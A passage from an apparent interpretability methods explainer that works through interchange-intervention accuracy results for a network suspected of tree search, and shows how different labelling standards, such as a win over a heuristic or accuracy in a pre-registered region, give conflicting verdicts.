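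The swapped variable is P1, the node one edge above the goal. Both trees in a pair have paths of the same length, and P1 from the source lies at the same depth in the base tree as the node it replaces. The investigator uses only pairs on which the climb and the best available heuristic predict different answers, and includes many trees with long side branches. Each explanation has an alignment of the same size, fitted on separate trees. We assume that the checks for inert locations, transferred answers and overly flexible maps passed. The test inputs are spread evenly over path lengths from three to ten edges.

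| Path length | Share of inputs | Swaps | IIA for search (95% interval) | IIA for the heuristic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3–4 edges | 25% | 400 | 0.99 (0.97–1.00) | 0.10 |
| 5–6 edges | 25% | 400 | 0.97 (0.95–0.98) | 0.12 |
| 7–8 edges | 25% | 400 | 0.70 (0.65–0.74) | 0.45 |
| 9–10 edges | 25% | 400 | 0.30 (0.26–0.35) | 0.73 |
| All | 100% | 1,600 | 0.74 | 0.35 |

In the registered region, 784 of 800 swaps (98%) succeeded. The 95% interval is about 97% to 99%, so the result supports the registered claim but would not support a claim that the true rate is above 98%.

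The four standards give this network different labels.

| Standard | Label |
|---|---|
| Curve of coverage against accuracy | None: search covers 50% of inputs at an IIA of 0.98, 75% at 0.89 and all of them at 0.74 |
| Near-perfect accuracy in a region fixed beforehand | Searcher on paths of three to six edges |
| Clear win over the best heuristic | Searcher, by 0.74 to 0.35 |
| High accuracy on long instances | Not a searcher, because the IIA is 0.30 on paths of nine or ten edges |

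The win over the heuristic gives the most generous label, but it depends on the mix of path lengths. If 80% of the test paths had nine or ten edges and the rest were spread evenly over the shorter lengths, the heuristic would win by 0.63 to 0.42, and the network would lose the label even though its weights hadn't changed. "Not a searcher" would also mislead as a general description, because readers would expect failures on the shorter half of the paths, where nearly every swap succeeds.

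The label "searcher on paths of three to six edges" still applies if the proportions of path lengths change, because it doesn't depend on how common each length is. The investigator could also claim that the network mostly follows the heuristic on paths of nine or ten edges, but would need to register that claim and test it on new trees.

Neither explanation is very accurate on paths of seven or eight edges. The network may search reliably on some of these trees by joining separate climbs, as Brinkmann's network does on some long paths. To find out, the investigator could sort the trees by whether another position in the input starts its climb from a useful node, then run new swaps on each group.
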